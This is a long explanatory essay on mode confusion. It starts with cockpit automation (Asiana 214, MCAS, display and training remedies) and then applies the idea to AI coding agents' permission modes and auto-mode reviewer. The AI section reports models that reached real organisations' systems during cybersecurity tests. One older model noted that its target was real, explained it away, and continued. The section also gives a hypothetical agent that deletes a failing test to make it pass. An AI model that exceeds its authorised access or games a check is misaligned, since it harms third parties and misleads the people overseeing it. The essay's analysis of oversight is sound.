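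Rushby suggested two other sources. One is the model in the training material with the rarely used exceptions removed, since Javaux's theory predicts that pilots will forget them. The other is a correct model of one aircraft, which can be compared with another aircraft that the same pilots will fly. This comparison might have been useful before Asiana 214, whose pilot flying expected the 777 to have a protection he knew from the A320. Similarly, Barshi, Degani and colleagues write in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that Boeing designed MCAS to reproduce the control feel and pitching behaviour of the previous 737. A model carried over from that aircraft would have had no transition for MCAS starting to trim, which is a blocking state.

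Another group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology works backwards from possible accidents instead of using formal state machines. Their method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts to mode confusion. *A systems-theoretic approach to analyze human-automation interactions* (Thomas, 2018) illustrates the steps with an automated parking system. The analyst starts with an unsafe action, such as the driver failing to steer, then lists beliefs that would make it seem reasonable, such as thinking that the system is on. Finally, the analyst asks how the driver could have come to believe this. In one scenario, the driver briefly grabbed the steering wheel and did not notice that this switched the system off.

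Analysts can start STPA before a detailed design exists, and they can include wrong beliefs about the surroundings as well as about the machine. But STPA does not search every sequence of events, and it still relies on the analyst's judgement about what people believe. Thomas's analysis of Asiana 214, for example, describes the pilot flying as reasoning that because both flight directors were off, the autothrottle was not in HOLD and would wake up. The pilot is unlikely to have reasoned this way, since it depends on a way out of HOLD that Boeing's manuals did not mention.

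Finally, a formal description usually assumes that the operator reads what the display shows. In the 747 experiment, most pilots did not correct the wrong mode in time, even though the right and wrong modes had different labels. A joint-state search that modeled an attentive pilot who knew both modes would have found nothing wrong with the display.

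## Remedies: displays, alerts, training and rules

Remedies can act at several points between a mode change and an accident. Designers can simplify the mode logic or make changes easier to notice, and airlines can teach pilots what each mode will do. If a crew is still confused, a protection system can limit the harm.

Pilots' reports give a rough idea of how much each remedy could achieve. *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (Feary, McCrobie and colleagues, 1998) cites an analysis of 184 automation surprises that crews reported between 1990 and 1994. Mistakes in entering the flight plan played a part in 46 per cent, equipment or database faults in 34 per cent, failure to detect or anticipate a mode change in 20 per cent and insufficient knowledge in 18 per cent. About 30 per cent of the reports fit more than one category. Even a perfect cue for mode changes would therefore have addressed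 only about a fifth of the surprises.

Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, found a similar spread in 234 reports from 2012. The surprise was an unexpected mode change in only 10 cases and an unexpected altitude or vertical path in 81, though missed mode changes may have caused some of the 81. Trippe and Mauro concluded that no single remedy would be enough.

### Fewer modes

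A typical airliner has about 25 modes, but Rosenkrans describes an experimental Boeing design with only seven. It uses the same modes in every phase of flight, and labels such as CLIMB and LEFT TURN name what the aircraft is doing. Each automatic mode corresponds to how a pilot would fly by hand. In the function m′ = f(m, u, x), the design reduces the number of possible values for m and simplifies f, so pilots have fewer rules to learn and remember.

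Rosenkrans gives no results from Boeing's prototype tests, so the design is promising but has no published error rates to support it. It could also fail if its shorter list of labels hides differences between autopilot states. The captain who lost his altitude capture had treated two autopilot states as one. If CLIMB covered two states that responded differently to the same knob, pilots could make the same mistake even with only seven modes.

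*Developing a Pilot-Centered Autoflight Interface* (2000) distinguishes functional complexity, which is roughly how much a system can do, from conceptual complexity, which is how much its user has to understand. A good redesign would reduce conceptual complexity without removing useful functions.

### Labels that stand out, and labels that describe behaviour

Most aircraft have kept their modes, so designers have tried to make mode changes more visible, usually by drawing a temporary box around the new label. Boeing researchers quoted by Rosenkrans found that pilots missed 30 to 40 per cent of the changes highlighted this way. He also cites a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the annunciator displayed normally. Eleven of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path.

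A box helps only a pilot who looks at it in time and knows what the label means. Feary and colleagues tried to make the meaning clearer by giving an MD-11 simulator a new annunciator that described the aircraft's behaviour instead of naming its control modes. Three groups of airline pilots each flew a complete flight. One group first took a training program on the vertical guidance logic, and another took the same training and used the new annunciator. Both performed better than the third group, and the pilots who also had the new annunciator performed best.

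No group used the new annunciator without the training, so the experiment cannot show whether the annunciator would help a pilot who had never learned the logic or had forgotten it. A description of current behaviour can also mislead if it leaves out the next change. For example, "Climbing to 16,000 feet" would be correct until a reversion stopped the climb.

### A picture of the vertical path

Pilots can see their planned route on a map, but they have often had to work out the vertical path from numbers and mode labels. Vakil (1996), in *Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display*, tested a side view of the flight path. The display showed the current mode, the modes expected to follow and the consequences of each change.

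Airline pilots used the display in a part-task simulator, in seven situations based on known problems. These included a failed altitude capture and an unexpected climb on approach after the aircraft exceeded its flap speed limit, much like the A320 reversion described earlier. The display significantly improved performance in some situations but made no difference where another display already showed the relevant information. It also improved the pilots' understanding overall, and Vakil did not see it harm performance in any situation. This suggests that the benefit came from information the other displays lacked, and not merely from having something new to look at.

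A side view of the projected path would have been especially helpful on Air Inter 148, where it could have shown a descent more than three times as steep as the crew intended. It would have helped less on Asiana 214 after the pilot flying disconnected the autopilot, because he was then choosing the path himself and the missing information was about speed. If the underlying data are wrong, a projected path can also make a wrong position look convincing, as the Royal Majesty's radar map did.

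Researchers were still testing such displays decades later. In *Evaluation of onboard system state and path awareness technologies during transport operations* (2020), Etherington, Kramer and colleagues compared one called "Automation Does What?" with a flight deck modelled on the Boeing 787. They described automation surprise and mode confusion as still common in airline flying.

### Touch, peripheral vision and sound

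A pilot can feel a vibration without looking at anything, so touch is a promising way to signal an uncommanded change. Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter tested this in 1999 with 21 flight instructors in a desktop simulator. A third had only the usual visual labels, a third only a vibrating device on the wrist, and a third both. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) reports that the group with only visual labels noticed 83 per cent of the changes, while the other two groups noticed nearly all. In one situation, vibration cut the response time from about five seconds to about two. In most others, it saved about one second.

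Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* adds that vibration had the greatest advantage when pilots were busiest and did not make them worse at following the flight path or spotting traffic. The device vibrated on the inner or outer side of the wrist to indicate which of two mode changes had occurred. Pilots confused the two in only seven of 168 cases.

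Sarter and Mark Nikolic also tried cues in peripheral vision, using either a more conspicuous mode label or a strip across the bottom of the pilot's screens. Pilots misidentified only one of 576 changes, but they missed many when they were busy. A follow-up study found that such cues work less well against a moving background of similar colours, as in a typical modern cockpit.

These are the clearest experimental results for any of the remedies, but the task was easier than an airline pilot's. The participants knew they were supposed to detect mode changes. This may be why even the visual group noticed 83 per cent of them, whereas Boeing's figures imply that pilots notice only 60 to 70 per cent. Each group also had only seven people.

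A real flight has many more kinds of change, and most are harmless, like those in the invented climb to 16,000 feet. If the device vibrated for every one, pilots might learn to ignore it. Sklar and Sarter also found that pilots sometimes missed a vibration when they were using the arm that wore the device. On Asiana 214, the change to HOLD happened while the pilot flying was pulling back the thrust levers. Even if he had felt a vibration, it would not have told him what HOLD meant.

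Designers can use sound for conditions that need attention soon. Rosenkrans describes FAA guidance that suggests an audible alert when the autopilot has been making a sustained correction, for example because of ice on the wings or a fuel imbalance. The alert should come before the autopilot reaches its limit and disconnects, which some specialists call "bark before bite". It would warn the pilots in Norman's thought experiment, where an autopilot silently corrects for a fuel leak. It would not help with a mode change that leaves the aircraft flying normally for the next minute.

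### Callouts

Many airlines require pilots to announce mode changes aloud. The pilot who speaks has to read the label first, and the other pilot gets a chance to catch a mistake. According to Rosenkrans, the Flight Safety Foundation's training materials recommend calling out every change. FAA circular AC 120-71B advises pilots to check the annunciator whenever they change a setting on the mode control panel.

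A US airline association advised pilots to scan the annunciator deliberately even when they had not selected anything. This is better than checking only after a selection, which would miss uncommanded changes.

Asiana 214 shows both the value and the limits of callouts. The pilot flying did not announce his last change to flight level change, so the pilot monitoring had one less chance to question it. But both pilots had called and checked HOLD earlier in the approach. A callout can show that both pilots know a mode's label without showing that either understands what the mode does. At Nagoya, the captain named the dangerous mode twice, and the aircraft still crashed.

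### Training that teaches the logic

Training acts on the pilot's mental model, and Feary and colleagues' results suggest that it works when it covers the automation's logic directly. Trippe and Mauro argue that pilots need to know what each mode controls, where it gets its targets and its data about the aircraft, and what it does on reaching those targets, but not the engineering details. The Turkish Airlines crew needed to know where the autothrottle got its height readings, and the pilot flying on Asiana 214 needed to know that the autothrottle controls nothing in HOLD.

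Pilots could learn how a system changes modes by exploring a simulation of it, changing one condition at a time and predicting the next mode. They could encounter an exception more often in an hour than in years of flying. Javaux and Sherry proposed a tutor to help pilots remember rules they rarely use.

But the MD-11 pilots flew the simulation after their training, so their results don't show how much they would remember a year later. Javaux's theory predicts that pilots' knowledge of the exceptions will fade again without practice. Pilots can also remember a rule and fail to apply it, as three did in the 737 experiment. Training can even strengthen a wrong mental model, as Asiana's incomplete demonstration of low-speed protection did.

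### More manual flying

Practicing manual flying does little to prevent mode confusion, but it can make recovery easier. Of the 200 cases in which Trippe and Mauro could identify how the crew recovered, pilots took manual control in 90 and kept using some automation in 110. Manual skill is therefore important, though pilots do not always need to switch off all the automation.

The pilot flying on Asiana 214 was already steering by hand and relying on the autothrottle for speed, so more practice at that combination would only have repeated the arrangement that failed. Practice with manual thrust as well would be more useful, because the pilot would have to control speed himself and would learn how much thrust a normal approach needs.

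### Protection against low speed in every mode

Low-speed protection does not require the crew to understand the mode, because it responds directly to the danger. After Asiana 214, the Avionics Systems Harmonization Working Group, an advisory group of manufacturers, pilots and regulators, studied how to provide it. *Low Energy Alerting* (2021), the group's report, proposes that new airliners give the crew a timely alert when the aircraft is slow, low and short of thrust on approach. Manufacturers could combine the alert with automatic protection, such as an increase in thrust. The alert should work in every combination of autopilot, flight director and autothrottle, including the one that left flight 214 unprotected.

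The hardest part is the timing. Suppose the alert has to make a crew add thrust by 114 knots, which was flight 214's speed at the last realistic chance to go around. The speed was falling by about 1.1 knots a second, and the pilot monitoring took about 11 seconds to act after noticing it:

alert speed ≈ 114 + (1.1 × 11) ≈ 126 knots

This is only 6 knots below the reference landing speed of 132. Manufacturers must already show in certification tests that an aircraft handles satisfactorily 5 knots below its reference speed, to allow for small lapses. An alert based on speed alone could therefore sound on many safe approaches, especially in gusty wind, and pilots might stop trusting it. The Avionics Systems Harmonization Working Group avoids this by considering speed, altitude and thrust together, since a brief loss of speed with the engines at approach power is less worrying than the same loss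 at idle.

Automatic protection can also make things worse. At Nagoya, the aircraft was badly out of trim when a stall protection added thrust, which pushed the nose up further. A faulty altimeter can make a system that relies on height act wrongly, as happened with the autothrottle at Amsterdam. A protection therefore needs its own checks on its data, and the crew needs to know when the protection is unavailable.

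### Software that infers what the pilot wants

Some researchers are trying to detect mode confusion as it happens. *Human-Machine Interaction (HMI) Issues*, a summary of one group's work, lists several methods, including intent inference and a type of hidden Markov model. A hidden Markov model estimates something that can't be observed directly, such as an intention, from a sequence of observations. In principle, the software would use the flight plan and the pilot's actions to estimate what the pilot wants, use the modes and targets to predict what the automation will do, and warn the crew if the two differ. This resembles the joint-state search, but it runs during the flight and uses evidence about an actual operator instead of assuming one.

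The lost altitude capture would be a good case for it. The captain had selected 5,000 feet and shown no sign of wanting to climb higher, so the software could have warned him when he cancelled the capture, while he still had time to level off.

The problem on Asiana 214 would have been harder for software to catch, because pilots sometimes hold idle thrust deliberately when they are too high, and the speed in HOLD looked right at first. The software would have needed to detect that nothing was controlling the speed, which it could do from the state of the aircraft without guessing what the pilot intended. In 2003, a US government and industry safety team recommended a similar alert for when the selected mode conflicts with the aircraft's energy.

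The group's summary gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so it is too early to say whether the methods would help crews. An unnecessary warning during a busy approach could distract the pilots.

### What the rules require

Section 25.1329, which covers flight guidance systems, is one of two sections of the certification rules for large aircraft that deal directly with these problems. The FAA rewrote it in 2006, for the first time since 1964, and agreed on matching requirements with its European counterpart. According to Flight Safety Foundation (2006), manufacturers must design the functions, controls, indications and alerts to minimise errors and confusion about the system's behaviour. Overriding the system must not create a hazard or an unsafe loss of speed.

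The section also requires a way to keep the aircraft within an acceptable speed range while the flight guidance system is in use. The accompanying guidance asks manufacturers to consider known causes of error, such as knobs that feel alike and a single control that sets different kinds of target, like the one on the Air Inter 148 aircraft.

Section 25.1302 applies to flight deck equipment more generally. European regulators adopted it in 2007 and the FAA in 2013. Under this rule, equipment must clearly show crews the effects of their actions and behave predictably and unambiguously. Where practicable, it must also help crews manage their errors.

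These requirements came too late for the 777, which regulators had certified in 1995, and manufacturers do not normally have to redesign existing aircraft to meet a new standard. They also leave much to judgement, because they use terms such as "minimise" and "unambiguous" without setting a limit on how many pilots may misunderstand a mode.

For aircraft already in service, the FAA relies more on guidance to airlines. In November 2022 it published AC 120-123, *Flightpath Management*, which advises airlines to treat control of the aircraft's path and energy as the pilots' main task, whatever automation they are using. It covers manual flying, monitoring and the use of automated systems. Like other advisory circulars, it is not binding.

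### What followed Asiana 214

The NTSB's recommendations after the accident included most of these remedies. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) to the FAA, the board asked for changes to training and design. A separate *Safety Recommendation* (2014) to Asiana dealt with the airline's procedures.

| Recipient | What the NTSB recommended | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | Require better 777 training on autothrottle modes, and a demonstration of when low-speed protection does not work | Pilots' mental models |
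| FAA | Convene experts to find the best ways of teaching automated systems | Training at all airlines |
| FAA | Review how the 777 controls airspeed, and develop guidance on more intuitive designs | Logic and displays |
| FAA | Have a panel develop requirements for low-energy alerts | The crew's chance to recover |
| Boeing | Explain in the 777 manual that turning off both flight directors, with the autopilot off, returns the autothrottle to SPD | Pilots' mental models |
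| Boeing | Develop and test a change that keeps its wide-body aircraft above a minimum energy | The consequences of confusion |
| Asiana | Reinforce callouts, and supervise new instructors until they are proficient | Monitoring by the other pilot |
| Asiana | Tell 777 pilots to turn off both flight directors on a visual approach if they are not following them | The mode itself |
| Asiana | Provide more manual flying in training and airline service | Manual skill |

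The advice about flight directors is the cleverest because it works even if pilots don't understand why. But it still depends on them turning off both flight directors, which the crew of flight 214 wrongly believed they had done.

The low-energy alert has the clearest history. The Avionics Systems Harmonization Working Group had reported to the FAA on low-speed alerts in 2011 and 2013, before the accident, but no new operating requirement had followed. The FAA gave the group the new task in January 2018, and the group delivered its proposal in 2021 without dissent. The FAA's page for the *Low Energy Alerting Final Report* (2021) still listed the recommendation as open in September 2025, 11 years after the NTSB's letter. The proposal would apply only to new designs and to major changes in existing ones.

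The 2022 flight path guidance covers some of the training changes the NTSB wanted. It is less clear how fully Boeing and Asiana carried out the recommendations addressed to them. Boeing had rejected the finding that the autoflight system's complexity contributed to the accident, so it had little reason to accept that the design needed changing.

### Redesign or training?

Those who favour redesign argue that training requires pilots to compensate for a system that is too hard to understand. In the 1990s, the journalist David Learmount quoted Victor Riley of Honeywell, who wanted "revolutionary, rather than evolutionary" improvement. Peter Johnson and Rachid Hourizi at the University of Bath took a similar view. *New system will improve interaction between autopilots and pilots* (2006) describes their prototype flight computer, which is based on the theory that misunderstandings arise from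 the autopilot's limited communication.

Flight Safety Foundation (1991) argued that once an airline has bought its equipment, the quality of the design makes little practical difference, because crews have to operate it safely anyway. It attributed problems more to differences in training between airlines than to differences between aircraft.

In Trippe and Mauro's reports, pilots' actions triggered 66 per cent of the surprises with an identifiable source, which seems to support training. But outside events had prompted 72 per cent of those actions. In 73 of the 140 cases, the pilot was trying to comply with a controller's instruction. Trippe and Mauro therefore recommend changing arrival and approach procedures too, so that crews have to reprogram the aircraft less often.

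The stronger evidence for redesign comes from Mauro and colleagues, who found that pilots' success in explaining a surprise depended on the event and not on their background. Better training might still raise everyone's scores, as it did in the MD-11 simulator. But a simpler rule helps even pilots who missed the training or forgot it, so redesign should be the first choice for a new aircraft. For the existing fleet, training is often the only remedy available soon.

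Mumaw reports in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* that a few redesigned interfaces reduced confusion and errors, but that interfaces in the newest airliners still changed little. He blames the cost of training, the risk of certification delays, and manufacturers' wish to let pilots fly several models under one type rating. These concerns can make even a clearer interface commercially unattractive because it is different.

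His alternative is an "interpreter" display that airlines could add to existing cockpits. It would show in simple graphics what the autoflight system is doing and what it will do next, while leaving the old modes and controls in place. This is a sensible compromise, but pilots would have one more display to monitor, and the exceptions in the underlying logic would remain.

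## What counts as a mode in an AI agent

As with autopilots, a mode in an AI agent is any setting that changes what the agent does with the same input, which is usually a request in ordinary language. An airline can give its pilots a list of their aircraft's modes, but people who delegate work to an AI agent have to assemble their own from the developer's documentation.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a faulty program and send the corrected files to the team's shared copy. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, would handle this same request differently in each of the six permission modes described in Anthropic's documentation. In plan mode, it investigates and proposes a repair. In Manual mode, it asks before most edits and commands. In "accept edits" mode, it edits the files freely but asks before sending them. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews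 the agent's actions in place of the programmer, and would normally allow both the edits and the sending. In "don't ask" mode, Claude Code denies any action that would otherwise need approval, and in "bypass permissions" mode it skips almost every check.

### Nine settings

Settings other than permission also matter. The table draws mainly on Claude Code's documentation as of October 2026, including Anthropic's *Model configuration* and *Create custom subagents*. A subagent is an agent that the main agent starts to do part of the work. The entry on network access describes Codex, a programming agent from OpenAI.

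| Setting | What it changes | How it can change without a command | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission level | Which actions the agent takes without asking | Auto mode pauses after repeated blocks; an administrator can end it | The status bar names the mode |
| Connected tools | Which programs and outside services the agent can use | A subagent loses some tools when it runs in the background | Usually no error |
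| Network access | Whether commands can reach the internet | In the cloud version, a setup phase can use the network before the agent starts | The documentation explains the two phases |
| AI model | How capable the agent is | Another model takes over if the first is overloaded or a safety check flags the content | A notice in the main conversation |
| Reasoning effort | How much the agent reads and checks | A skill (a stored set of instructions) can set its own level for one turn | The level the user set, which may differ from the one in force |
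| Standing instructions | The rules that apply to every request | Rules tied to particular files load when the agent opens one | A command lists what has loaded |
| Memory | What the agent carries over from earlier sessions | It loads before the user types anything | A command lists what has loaded |
| Shortened context | How much of the conversation the agent still has | Claude Code summarises long conversations automatically | A command shows how full the context is |
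| Subagents | Who does part of the work, and with which settings | The main agent starts one when a task matches its description | The subagent's name and task; another command shows its model |

Users therefore have some indication of most of these settings, but they have to look in several places. The status bar shows only the permission setting. According to Anthropic, the context (all the text the model works from) also includes content that never appears in the user's terminal.

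Two of the built-in subagents start without the user's standing instructions, to keep their research quick and cheap. A user who has written a rule meant to apply to every request may not expect these subagents to run without it.

### Changes nobody asked for

Claude Code's auto mode has a close counterpart to a cockpit mode reversion. If the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action in question, so a user who means to permit only that action also restores automatic approval for the ones that follow.

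Claude Code can switch to another AI model in two situations, and the switch lasts longer in one than in the other. If the chosen model is overloaded and the user has configured a substitute, the substitute handles the current request and the original model handles the next one. If a safety check flags something in the conversation, a less capable model takes over and stays until the user switches back. A user who knows only about the first kind of switch may expect the original model to come back on its own, much as the pilot flying on Asiana 214 expected automatic speed control to resume.

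The user sees a notice of the switch, but the cause can be hard to find. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the safety check covers files, search results and memory as well as the latest message, so text the user never typed can trigger it.

Some settings change together. Claude Code has an option that uses a stronger model in plan mode and a faster one afterwards. With this option on, approving the plan changes both the agent's permissions and its model, just as one button on the A320 changed both the steering and descent modes.

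The same keys can also do different things at different times, which leads to the oldest kind of mode error. Shift+Tab normally moves Claude Code to its next permission mode, but while a plan is waiting for approval, it approves the plan and the agent starts editing. A user trying to leave plan mode could approve a plan she meant to reject.

Plan mode also has an exception of the kind that pilots forget. Claude Code normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan, but not in terminal sessions where the user has made bypass mode available. The status bar shows plan mode in both cases.

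Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* says reasoning effort affects not only thinking time but also how many files the agent reads, how much it verifies and how far it goes before checking in with the user. Users can easily mistake it for thinking time alone. The label at the top of the session shows the level the user has chosen, even if the agent is still working at the previous one.

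WinBuzzer (2026) reports that a safeguard in Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, could degrade or alter answers without notice when it flagged someone as possibly using them to train another model. In June 2026 Anthropic apologised and said that flagged requests would instead switch visibly to a different model. Under the original safeguard, users could not have detected the change however closely they watched the display. The Lion Air pilots were in the same position with MCAS, though with far more at stake.

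### How many combinations

If each of the first eight settings in the table had three possible values, there would be 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations, compared with 480 for the hypothetical airliner. The ninth setting adds a subagent with its own settings. If those vary independently, the two agents together would have 6,561², or about 43 million, combinations.

The real number could be smaller, because a subagent inherits many of its settings. The count is also lower for Codex, which separates what the agent can do from when it must ask. OpenAI lists three common levels of access (reading only, writing within the project, and full access) and three common approval policies. One policy never stops for approval, and under the other two, either the user or a reviewing agent can give it. That makes 3 × (2 × 2 + 1) = 15 distinct arrangements, which a person could learn.

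A model checker could cope with 43 million combinations. The harder problem is that nobody can write down the rules the program would search.

### Where the comparison with an autopilot fails

An autopilot's designers chose its modes and wrote the logic that connects them. In the function m′ = f(m, u, x), the pilot's input u is one of a limited number of knob settings and button presses. An agent's u can be any text, and its x includes every file and web page it reads. Even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ different ten-word instructions. Most would be nonsense, but no developer could list the rest and document what the agent does with each.

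Text can also work like a switch. In Claude Code, typing "ultrathink" can raise the reasoning effort for one turn, whereas "think hard" is ordinary text. Claude Code usefully colours the word when it will raise the level. An instruction such as "don't push" is less clearly a switch. In auto mode, the reviewing model treats it as a prohibition but has to find it in the conversation each time. If Claude Code has since summarised the conversation and dropped that message, the prohibition can disappear.

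The other difference is that an agent can respond differently to identical inputs. A better description than f is a probability:

p(a | m, u, x)

This is the chance that the agent takes action a, given its settings, the request and the surroundings. If an agent does something unwanted in 2 per cent of runs, a supervisor who watches ten runs has an 82 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰) of never seeing it. The eleventh run could then surprise her even if she knows every setting.

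The documentation also keeps changing. A mode's meaning can differ from one week to the next, which airline pilots don't normally experience. Many of Claude Code's rules apply only from a particular software version. One update extended auto mode as the starting mode to every subscription plan, when some had previously started in Manual. The model selected by a short name such as "opus" also changes over time, unless the user specifies an exact version.

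### Colleagues and shared intent

These differences support a stronger objection, that "mode" is the wrong concept for an agent. A manager who delegates work to a colleague doesn't ask what mode he is in. She wants to know whether he understands her goal, what to leave alone and when to come back to her. If they share that understanding, he can deal sensibly with situations neither of them foresaw.

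Anthropic also recommends that users of its most capable models describe the outcome they want and let the model plan the steps. An agent working this way can go wrong even when every setting is correct. For example, a programmer asks it to make a failing test pass, and it deletes the test. The permission level was right, the agent had the access it needed, and the status bar was accurate. The mistake was about what the programmer wanted, and a better mode label would not have prevented it.

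The objection is convincing about how an agent interprets a request, but much weaker about what the agent can access. Even a colleague with excellent judgement either has a key to the server room or doesn't, and the manager can check without knowing his intentions.

Permissions and access work the same way for agents. A rule in Claude Code that denies an action applies in all six permission modes, including the one that skips almost every other check. Anthropic recommends using such a rule rather than an instruction in the conversation when a limit must be guaranteed. OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation* describes a similar boundary, in which the agent runs with network access off by default and, on a user's own computer, the operating system enforces the limits on what it can access. These restrictions hold even if the model has misunderstood the request.

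They still need careful design. Some of Claude Code's rules match a command as written, so they can miss a command that the agent writes in a different form. A clear rule can therefore cover less than the user thinks. Engineers can test for that kind of gap, but they have no equivalent test for whether an agent and its user have the same purpose in mind.

The concept of a mode is useful for an agent's permissions, access, model and effort, because someone can check what they believe about each setting against a recorded value. Shared intent is the better concept for the request itself. Standing instructions and memory fall between the two, because a user can check whether they have loaded but not exactly how the agent will apply them.

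### Users without a pilot's training

Airline pilots take a course on each aircraft type and have regular simulator checks, but they still misunderstand modes. Most people who use an agent have no comparable training. When Claude Code first starts in auto mode by default, a terminal user sees one notice with a link to the documentation.

Car drivers are a closer comparison, because many learn their car's automation by using it. Degani lost track of his cruise control even though he studied modes professionally. Byrnes and Sturton's analysis suggests that experience with one car may not transfer to another.

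Agents have the same problem with familiar names. Anthropic sets its effort scale separately for each model, so "medium" can mean different things on different models. Neither Degani's experience nor Byrnes and Sturton's analysis measures how many drivers become confused, so they can't provide a rate for agent users. But they suggest that using a system every day may not be enough to learn its modes.

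### An evaluation with the internet on

Even specialists can be wrong about a setting with only two values, such as whether an agent has internet access. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the tests used simulated targets supplied by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection on, and neither knew.

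This was mode confusion by the definition used here, because the operators believed network access was off when it was on. The earliest incidents were in April and Anthropic found them in late July, so the error lasted at least 12 weeks. By comparison, the officers of the Royal Majesty were wrong about their GPS receiver for 33 hours.

The error was hard to notice from the results. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had reached the real organisations, or about one in 23,500, so someone who read a few hundred transcripts would probably have seen nothing wrong. The setting was much easier to check. Anthropic acknowledges that testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

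The joint-state method included the machine's state and the operators' belief, but an agent can add a third item, the written description of its situation that the model receives. In this case the description matched the operators' belief, and both were wrong. Anyone who checked the instructions to see whether the internet was off would have found the same mistake there.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. As the models' developer, it has an obvious interest in that interpretation. Press coverage, such as *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), reported the company's own disclosure. Anthropic said it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

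Anthropic attributes only part of what happened to the network setting. In four runs of the same test, an older model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real. In two of them, it explained this away by treating the real company as part of the exercise. It continued in all four. A newer internal model stopped once the evidence showed that its target was real, though Anthropic says it should have stopped sooner. These runs were not a controlled comparison, so they can't establish that newer models behave better.

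The test instructions also set no limits on where the models could look. Anthropic thinks clearly stating which systems were off limits would probably have kept the models from using the internet at all. The operators therefore made two mistakes, one about the state of the system and one in their instructions to the models. Switching off the internet connection would have prevented the harm however the models interpreted those instructions.

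## What an AI agent must show the person supervising it

A supervisor can learn what an agent can reach by checking its network connection, but not what it is trying to do. Roboticists have studied how robots can make their aims clear, because a person clearing a table beside one has to work out which object it is reaching for.

### Legible and predictable motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two easily confused properties, predictability and legibility. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer the goal quickly and confidently.

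Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turn the inference into a formula. They assume that the observer expects the robot to act efficiently, so she favours goals that the movement so far would be an efficient way of reaching:

P(G | movement from S to Q) ∝ P(G) × exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q))

S is where the hand started and Q is where it is now. P(G) is how likely the observer thought goal G was beforehand, and V_G is the lowest cost of reaching G from a given point. Their version also includes the cost of the movement so far, which cancels out because it is the same for every goal.

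Suppose two objects stand 20 centimetres apart, 50 centimetres in front of a robot's hand, and the observer thinks each is equally likely to be the target. The formula uses path length, measured here in units of 10 centimetres. The robot is reaching for the right-hand object. If its hand goes straight there, at the halfway point it is 25.5 centimetres from that object and 29.2 from the left-hand one, and the formula gives the right-hand object a probability of 59 per cent. If the hand instead swings 10 centimetres further to the right, it is still 25.5 centimetres from the right-hand object but 35.4 from the left-hand one, and the probability rises to 73 per cent. The straight path is more predictable, while the curved one is more legible but at least 7 per cent longer. The exact percentages depend on the unit of length, which sets how strictly the observer expects the robot to move efficiently.

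Dragan and Srinivasa score a movement's legibility by averaging the probability of the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part. They tested the distinction between legible and predictable movements on 432 people recruited online, using videos of a moving dot, a human arm and a two-armed robot called HERB. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Correct guesses scored higher the earlier they came. The legible movements averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, a statistically small difference.

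Other participants rated how well each movement matched their expectations. The movement meant to be predictable scored higher for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to move, each described a different path. A designer who wants a machine to be predictable therefore has to know what its observers expect, and guessing an operator's mental model is difficult for the same reason.

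*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) found that when a robot exaggerated its movement so much that it strayed too far from the path people expected, they became confused and less sure of its intent.

### From movements to delegated tasks

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes how later researchers extended legibility from movements to task plans, and to observers who see only part of what a machine does. In some of the work that *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) reviews, a machine communicates its goal through its actions, which is useful when it has no other way to tell the observer.

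An AI agent can usually state its goal in words, which takes much less effort than the detour a robot makes to show its goal. But the statement is less reliable, because an agent can describe one thing and do another, whereas the detour is part of the robot's action.

An agent also has to infer what the person it works for wants. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) argues that a robot helping a user reach a goal that only the user knows should reveal what it believes the goal is and how confident it is.

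Suppose a programmer asks an agent to tidy a code repository, the shared store of a program's files and their past versions. "Tidy" could mean deleting unused files, rearranging folders or reformatting the code. The agent needs to say which meaning it has adopted, because it would probably start by listing and reading files in all three cases, and an observer could hardly tell them apart at first.

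For an agent, then, legibility is how readily an observer can tell its present state, aims and next actions from what it shows.

### Six requirements from the cockpit

Cockpit research suggests which facts an agent most needs to show. The table illustrates them with invented messages from the repository task. In this example, the programmer has allowed the agent to delete unused files and old branches (separate lines of work) but told it to leave the release folder alone.

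| What to show | Cockpit finding behind it | Message in the repository task |
|---|---|---|
| What is active and what is armed | Degani's car looked the same whether or not the cruise control had a stored speed to return to | "Editing a private copy. If the tests pass, the changes will merge into the shared copy automatically." |
| Changes nobody commanded | None of the three pilots on Asiana 214 remembered seeing the autothrottle change to HOLD | "A different model took over at 14:10 and will stay until you switch back." |
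| Where a protection does not apply | The 777's low-speed protection did not work in HOLD | "You can restore deleted files, except for 12 that nobody ever saved to the repository." |
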